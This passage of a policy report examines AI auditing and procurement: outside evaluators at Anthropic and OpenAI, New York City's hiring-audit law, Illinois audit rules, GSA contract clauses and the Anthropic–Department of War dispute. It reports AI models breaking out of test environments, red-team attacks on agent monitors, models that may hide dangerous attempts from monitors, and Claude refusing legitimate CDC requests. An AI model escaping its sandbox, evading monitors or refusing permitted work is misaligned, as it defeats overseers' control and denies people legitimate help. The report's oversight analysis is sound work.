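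The evidence of the unnoticed internet connection behind Anthropic's four break-ins was in the transcripts, so access to the weights would not have exposed it. Anthropic came across the fourth case because it was assembling those transcripts for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had reported anything.

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing still holds.

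Giving auditors more access also gives attackers more places to steal from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its machines, but the auditors then depend on the developer for their tools.

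### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented AI audit requirement so far. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applications. Employers may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city passed the law in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023.

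The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to change anything after a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

A good ratio can also be misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to let auditors merge data from different positions and even different employers. Suppose a tool advances 160 of 800 men and 20 of 200 women for warehouse jobs, so women are half as likely to advance. For office jobs, it advances 30% of 200 men and 30% of 800 women. Across both jobs, it advances 22% of men and 26% of women. An audit of the merged data would suggest that women do slightly better and would miss the disparity in warehouse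 jobs.

Two careful auditors could disagree about the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits made under the law and reported problems with the data, the demographic categories and the metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to help employers comply, so they had seen these problems in practice but also had a product to promote.

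These weaknesses matter only for employers who commission an audit, and few seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer who gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each, is covered. If the score counts for 30% and the interview for 40%, the law no longer applies. Most recruiters don't use explicit weights, so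 the employer can usually decide that a person's judgement counts for more.

An employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. When no audit appears on a website, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or uses one but considers it exempt. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nobody can calculate the law's coverage from public documents, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit.

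The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential instances that the department had missed (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). If all 17 were real violations, the department's reviews caught about 6% of the violations at those companies.

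The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Complaints don't solve this problem, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. An employer who discloses nothing is therefore less likely to get caught than one who publishes an incomplete audit.

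DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. A second review of the same 32 companies would show whether enforcement has improved. Neither the student investigators nor the Comptroller measured whether hiring became less biased. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may help but might not cover the applicants they reject.

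### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois has avoided New York City's worst problem by making it easier to check who must be audited. Its requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to a summary by Latham & Watkins (2026). Few companies qualify, and those that do could not easily deny that they build AI. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

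Every year, the developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it follows its published safety framework. The auditor must also evaluate whether the developer's internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Carahsoft. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

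Developers write their own frameworks, which limits how much an audit of compliance can achieve. If a framework requires testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons but omits checks on the network settings of test environments, a developer could comply fully and still repeat the 2026 break-ins. The Act reduces this problem by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects. The subjects listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) include cybersecurity and the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. An auditor who searches thoroughly for material gaps could flag the missing network check, but one who interprets the task narrowly could ignore it.

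The depth of an audit matters as much as its subject. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, proposed four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit with restricted access, much like the outside testing that developers already arrange. The highest is continuous verification that is designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Such a scale could stop companies from using the word "audit" for both two weeks of chatbot questions and a year of full access. It doesn't ensure that the findings are correct, and nobody has yet shown that audits at the higher levels catch more faults.

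MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build up auditing expertise. The profession needs that time, since METR says that it and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the number of assessments companies and governments request (quoted in Haggstrom, *The situation we are in*).

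### What METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has done much of the published outside work on frontier developers. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee again found new weaknesses in only three weeks.

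These exercises are good evidence that capable outsiders find faults the companies have missed, but they don't show that the outsiders found every fault. METR's March findings did not include Claude's January break-in, for example, because METR was attacking monitoring systems rather than searching old test records.

On 14 October 2026, METR set out its general approach to risk assessment and a proposal for assessing companies' controls. Its planned work at OpenAI has two corresponding parts, described in an OpenAI announcement that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. In the first, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR gets samples of the model from different stages of training, records of what the model did, and the monitoring records. In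 the second, which METR and OpenAI had agreed only preliminarily, METR would test the monitors themselves.

The two parts measure different things, and their results can be combined. If a model attempts something dangerous in one run in 10,000 and the monitors catch 90% of attempts, about one run in 100,000 contains an attempt that goes unnoticed. A company might overestimate the risk if it knew only how often the model makes attempts, or underestimate it if it knew only what share the monitors catch. The calculation assumes that the monitors catch real attempts as often as the ones METR stages, which is doubtful if the model learns to hide its attempts.

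The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed considerably during 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication.

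The closer access soon led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a gap between the public and private versions of the report that METR could see only because it had the private one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

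Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up its rivals. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could add to the risk. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

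METR has published less about the Anthropic break-ins. On 28 July it published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR. By 5 December, METR's home page featured a short investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but no report on Anthropic's four cases. For those cases, the public still depends mainly on Anthropic's own account, which the company substantially revised between July and September.

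Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report on AISI's website, so readers can compare the two. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed the test that went wrong, so it is a better judge of the model than of the test environment.

### Auditors and the companies they depend on

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to report favorably on the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central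 fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Illinois has adopted only part of this remedy. It bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. But AI companies give it access to their models and computing credit, and an evaluator that works on a company's laptops in the company's offices also depends on its goodwill. Even if Anthropic has never paid METR a fee, it could decline to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing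 report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and their independence varies. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

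Apollo's agreement sets a different rule for what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if an employee misremembers, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

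### Auditing without an agreed standard

The auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and an instrument to measure against it, but auditors of frontier models usually have neither. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a company could pick the one it expected to be more lenient.

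Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes auditing a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The second claim is specific enough for a single transcript of an attempt to disprove it, unlike "our models are safe". The developer might choose only claims it expects to hold up, so the auditor needs some say in which claims to test.

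Cotra's preferred remedy is to publish the evidence so that other researchers can criticise and improve the methods. This conflicts with the redactions at Anthropic. One compromise would be to publish the methods in full and withhold only the results that could help a rival. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

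### After the findings

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. In New York City, an employer whose audit shows a terrible impact ratio still meets the audit law's requirements by publishing it.

Some evidence suggests that audit findings lead to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to show this. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change its public report accordingly. That change would correct a document, though, which is much easier for a company than improving its safeguards.

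A published table listing each finding, its repair deadline and the date an independent party confirmed the repair would help show whether audits reduce harm. For vulnerabilities in monitoring systems, the auditor could repeat the attacks a few months later and count how many still worked. METR's planned second assessment of OpenAI's monitors could do this. The auditor should also try some new attacks, since a company may fix only the listed weaknesses and leave similar ones open.

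Even a thorough audit goes out of date. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July appeared nearly four months later, on 5 November. By then, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The problem is worse when audits are only required annually. In New York City, the supplier of a hiring tool could retrain it the day after an audit, and the employer could rely on the old result for up to a year.

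More frequent audits would help, but frontier developers release models faster than auditors can write reports. Auditors can instead focus on things that change more slowly than the model, such as whether staff check every network connection before a test and how quickly they respond to an alarm. The company can also rerun a fixed set of the auditor's tests after each update and call the auditor back if the results change by more than an agreed amount. Evaluators embedded in the company could notice changes even sooner, but they may become reluctant to embarrass its staff after sharing an office with them for years.

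## What can procurement terms require and enforce?

Unlike an auditor, who usually has to persuade a company to fix a fault, a buyer can refuse to pay or switch suppliers if the contract gives it that right and another supplier exists.

### How a term becomes a control

A contract term needs five parts to work as a control. The trigger is the event that activates the term, and the duty is what the seller must then do. The evidence lets the buyer check whether the seller did it, and the remedy is what the buyer can do if the seller didn't. A flow-down clause extends the duty to the seller's suppliers.

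Suppose a city buys software to sort housing benefit applications, and the seller must report errors within ten days or lose a month's payment. If the contract doesn't define "error", there is no clear trigger for a report, and the seller can call a wrongful rejection a borderline case. If the seller's only duty is to "take errors seriously", nobody can prove a breach. Without access to the records, the city learns of errors only from the seller, which has a reason not to report them. Without a remedy, the city can only complain. Without flow-down, which extends the contract's terms to the seller's own suppliers, the seller may not know why errors began, because the company that supplies its AI model changed the model without telling it.

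Reporting requirements and penalties also have to work together. A seller that loses money for each error it reports will report fewer errors, so the contract should penalize late or missing reports, not the errors themselves.

### Terms for an agent that makes payments

Suppose the same city now wants an agent to pay housing grants. The contract might include the terms below. The figures are invented, and a real city would adjust them to the size of its grants.

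| Term | What the contract could require | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | The agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time and $20,000 a day, and only to accounts the city has approved. The city's bank blocks anything else until a named employee approves it. | One fault can empty the account |
| Logs | The seller records each payment, the reason for it and the model version, and sends the city a copy the same day | The city can't tell which payments were wrong or prove a breach |
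| Updates | The seller gives 30 days' notice of a new model and lets the city try it beside the old one. Urgent security fixes can go in at once, with notice within a day. | The city's test results describe a version that no longer runs |
| Testing after award | The city may test the live system at any time with invented claims | The city has to trust the seller's own tests |
| Suspension | The city can stop the agent without proving a breach, and payments must cease within five minutes | The agent keeps paying while the lawyers argue |
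| Exit | The seller hands over the records in a common format, cancels the agent's passwords and helps for 90 days | The city keeps a bad system because it can't manage without it |

The spending limit is the most reliable of these terms because it works before anyone notices a fault, if the bank enforces it. Telling the agent not to spend more than $20,000 a day is much weaker, since the agent might ignore the instruction. But even an enforced daily limit only slows the losses. The city can lose at most $60,000 if it notices a fault after three days, but about $4.2 million if the fault goes unnoticed for seven months, as Anthropic's January break-in did.

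The testing term also needs to specify the number of test claims. If the contract allows no more than one wrong payment in 1,000, the city would need about 3,000 test claims without an error to be reasonably confident that the agent meets this standard, by the rule of three. An agent with 20 times the allowed error rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing a 50-claim test.

All six terms depend on flow-down, which means putting matching requirements in the seller's contracts with its own suppliers. The seller probably rents its model from a developer and sends the money through a payment company. If the developer can replace the model without warning, the seller can't give the city 30 days' notice, whatever its contract with the city requires.

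The contract should also include remedies milder than termination, such as a lower daily limit until the agent passes a new test. Ending the contract would leave the city without a way to pay grants, so a threat to end it over 20 wrong payments isn't very believable.

### The US federal rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set requirements for federal AI purchases in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025. The memorandum applies to most AI contracts that agencies have put out to bid since that autumn, but not to national security systems. Agencies must stop sellers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and protect themselves against dependence on one seller. They must also favour American AI and seek terms for continued testing and monitoring.

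M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI" by requiring agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Sellers must provide basic documents, such as the model's acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. Neither memorandum's requirements bind a seller until an agency writes them into a contract.

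The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, has tried to do this with a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was very broad, and industry objected. GSA published a narrower version in June and the final text at the end of September. The table draws on the March text and on the comparison in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). For the final version, it draws on two accounts, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026).

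| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any AI a contractor supplies or uses for the contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | LLM products the government buys, including agents and document tools, but not contractors' internal tools |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Must "ensure" that the system follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
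| Which suppliers must comply | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four kinds of supplier, each with its own duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after a breach | Seller pays reasonable costs | Seller pays, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Seller pays up to 25% of the affected order |

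The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before the formal rulemaking that will follow. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA set 6 November as the date for adding it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents harm.

Most of the changes since March made the clause easier for sellers to accept, but the government's right to suspend a system grew stronger. The June version also required an agency to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A notice period is reasonable before ending a contract but would be dangerous when an agency needs to stop an AI agent, so it helps to keep the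 right to suspend separate from the right to terminate.

The flow-down duties changed the most. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some AI suppliers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a federal project. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. A company that publishes its weights may never speak to the people who download them. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer proposed that obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this.

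This makes compliance easier, but a developer that hands over a finished model and never touches government data apparently has no duties under the clause, even if the fault lies in the model. The main contractor remains responsible and can refund money, but it can't retrain the developer's model and may understand it no better than the agency does.

### Which duties concern safety?

A contract can include extensive AI terms and still do little to prevent a dangerous action. GSA's March draft required sellers to keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. It also gave the government ownership of any custom version of a model and banned foreign AI systems. These terms protect privacy, property and national interests, but a seller could meet all of them and still supply an agent that pays the wrong people.

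The duties that bear most directly on safety covered oversight, changes and testing. Sellers had to let officials intervene and had to summarise the steps an agent took to reach its result. They had to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old version. The government could test the live system at any time with its own questions. It didn't have to show these to the seller, which makes it harder for a seller to train a model just to pass.

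The final clause keeps the government's right to test. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice of a change, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. A buyer who receives only notice knows that something will change but not whether the new version is worse.

Several of the safety duties have weak triggers or short time limits. The seller has seven days to report a change that weakens safety guardrails, and the March draft started the count when the seller identified the change. An agent making 1,000 payments a day could make 7,000 payments under weaker guardrails before the seller had to report the change.

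The March draft also gave sellers 72 hours to report an "incident", using the federal definition from information security law. That definition clearly covers a hacker stealing files, but it might not cover an agent that paid 300 wrong people with no hacker involved. The draft required sellers to keep the logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in.

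The draft required sellers to pay for removing a system if the agency ended the contract because the system broke the neutrality principles. Oddly, it required no such payment for a breach of the safety duties.

Neutrality is also hard to enforce fairly. The final clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final version leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did. Still, a seller can't easily test for a fault that nobody has defined, and an official who dislikes a seller could find it almost anywhere.

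### The EU's model clauses

The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI, last revised in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others, and both are voluntary.

The clauses follow the structure of the AI Act. In the full version, the supplier must manage risks, use suitable data, provide documentation, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The buyer can have the system audited, and the supplier must help the buyer explain individual decisions, such as why a town's software refused someone a parking permit.

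The EU's model clauses are more about safety and fairness than GSA's clause, and they have no equivalent of the American rules on ideology or the seller's nationality. But they leave payment, liability and governing law to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them to a weak contract gets a long list of duties and few ways to enforce them. GSA's clause covers fewer of the risks, but it includes a right to suspend the system at any time, which is easy to use.

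### What governments' contracts contain

Most state contracts in the US contain few terms of either kind. Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number per 100 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 1,350 |
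| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 93 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 53 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 42 |

The right-hand column, calculated from the study's totals, is easier to interpret than the percentages. On average, contracts had less than one transparency provision each and less than one fairness provision for every two contracts. Since some contracts probably had several, many must have had none.

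The 77% figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. Boilerplate includes indemnification, which makes one side cover the other's losses and can be what makes another duty enforceable. The share of boilerplate would also rise if a state's lawyers added five harmless clauses about floods and strikes. And counting provisions doesn't show whether anyone used them, so a state that exercises one audit right every year could be better off than one that ignores ten.

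Kim and Kesari's best example of the harm from missing terms is MiDAS, the system Michigan bought to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. They give its false-positive rate as 93% and write that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits of performance. A term that let the state check a sample of accusations would have exposed the problem quickly, because if 93% were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain about 19 wrong ones. But agency staff would still have had to check the sample and act on the results, and the state could have chosen to do both without a contract term.

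The contract that replaced MiDAS was larger, was projected to run for ten years, and had no meaningful provisions of this kind either.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in its 2026 report GAO-26-107859 that agencies lacked people with the expertise to buy AI and that some could not obtain the testing terms they wanted. Model clauses can help with the lack of expertise, because an official can copy a good testing term without knowing how to write one, but they don't help if the seller refuses to sign.

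San José's Digital Privacy Office saves scarce expertise by sorting proposed purchases by risk. It approves low-risk ones without delay and requires sellers of high-risk systems to complete a fact sheet on data, performance and updates. Kim and Kesari want states to copy this process and to make contract renewal depend on test results. They don't report how many faults the city's reviews have caught, so we know only that a city can run such a process with its existing staff.

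### When a contract loosens the limits

Terms can also remove a seller's limits on its system. GSA's March draft would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". A developer that blocked certain requests as too dangerous would have had to unblock them for the government, although the draft didn't require it to retrain the model.

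A government can have legitimate reasons to want this. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous diseases makes sense for the general public, but it gets in the way at an agency whose job is to study them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an agency might reasonably prefer not to depend on a seller's goodwill.

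GSA dropped both provisions in June and limited the licence to the purposes defined in each contract or order. The final clause still overrides a seller's terms of service where they conflict, so a seller that wants to keep a restriction needs to negotiate it openly.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, went further than GSA. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for buying AI must permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms did not meet this requirement because they prohibited some lawful uses.

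The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

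In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

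The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that a promise to stay within the law would give Americans little protection, because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

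The department argued that elected and appointed officials, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the military fights. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the department would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a conflict. He also said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

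On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

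The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the second designation in another court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

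On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Until it does, the September ruling remains the latest, and the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

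The restrictions at the centre of this dispute were weak controls. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. The contract restricted the department's use but provided no evidence of compliance, so the department could have broken it without Anthropic finding out. This makes the fear that Anthropic would interfere mid-operation look rather exaggerated.

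The department's longer-term worry was more reasonable. Installed models don't change, so a buyer that wants a better one has to go back to the seller, who can refuse or ask for new conditions. But the department could have dealt with this by buying from several companies. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, it used a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

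Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons. If the department's position prevails, contracts will require only that such uses be lawful, and the department will rely on its own tests to judge whether AI can do them reliably.

### Bargaining power and dependence

The Department of War could make its demand because other companies wanted its business. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. If one developer insists on a safety restriction and its rivals don't, a large buyer can choose a rival.

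A single state AI contract is usually too small to make a large developer change how it releases models. The median contract in Kim and Kesari's data was worth about $1 million. Small buyers can pool their demand through a cooperative purchasing platform, where one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. More than four in five of the contracts came through one such platform. Pooling gives buyers more power over the terms, but governments that adopt them also inherit the lead state's mistakes. If the lead state forgets to ask for a right to test, dozens of other governments may go without one.

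GSA pools federal demand in a similar way. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) describes a 27-month agreement that gives agencies cheaper access to OpenAI's models. A central negotiator could use its position to ask for better safety terms as well as lower prices, though officials can publicize a discount more easily than a good testing clause.

Even a powerful buyer loses leverage once it depends on a product. The department called Claude an unacceptable threat to national security but allowed up to 180 days to remove it, presumably because it could not replace it any faster. State AI contracts in Kim and Kesari's data last seven years on average, so a state signing one today has to write terms for models that nobody has designed yet. Sellers may also claim that the information a buyer needs is secret. An Idaho state agency refused to disclose how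 it allocated benefits because it considered the formula the seller's trade secret.

Shorter contracts make it easier for an agency to replace a system, as do records in a format that another company's system can read. An agency could also keep a second system ready, which costs money but makes its threat to suspend the first much more believable. GSA's cap limits what the seller pays toward a replacement to 25% of the affected order's value. If the order was worth $1 million and replacing the failed system costs $600,000, the seller pays at most $250,000. The agency would have to pay at least $350,000 itself, which gives it a reason to put up with a bad system.

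### What a contract cannot reach

If a city cancels its contract because an AI agent paid the wrong people, the seller can offer the same agent to another city, which may never hear about the fault. Requiring sellers to tell all their customers about serious faults would help, but a seller has little reason to accept that term from a single customer.

Contracts with customers also cover little of what happens before a sale. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests run by developers and their contractors, and a hospital's contract for Claude would not have given the hospital the right to inspect those tests. Governments can control such activity through regulation, as the US did with its June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, but buying less from a company is a clumsy way to do it.

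The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows how limited a buyer's power is. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. In court, the government's lawyers said the formal designation would not stop contractors from using Claude in work for their other customers or even, under a general licence, to write software for the military, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

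A large buyer's terms can still help other buyers indirectly. If GSA's clause leads developers to build a tool that lets customers test a new model before the old one is withdrawn, offering it to all customers may cost little. Zava suggests that private buyers ask for the same terms but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

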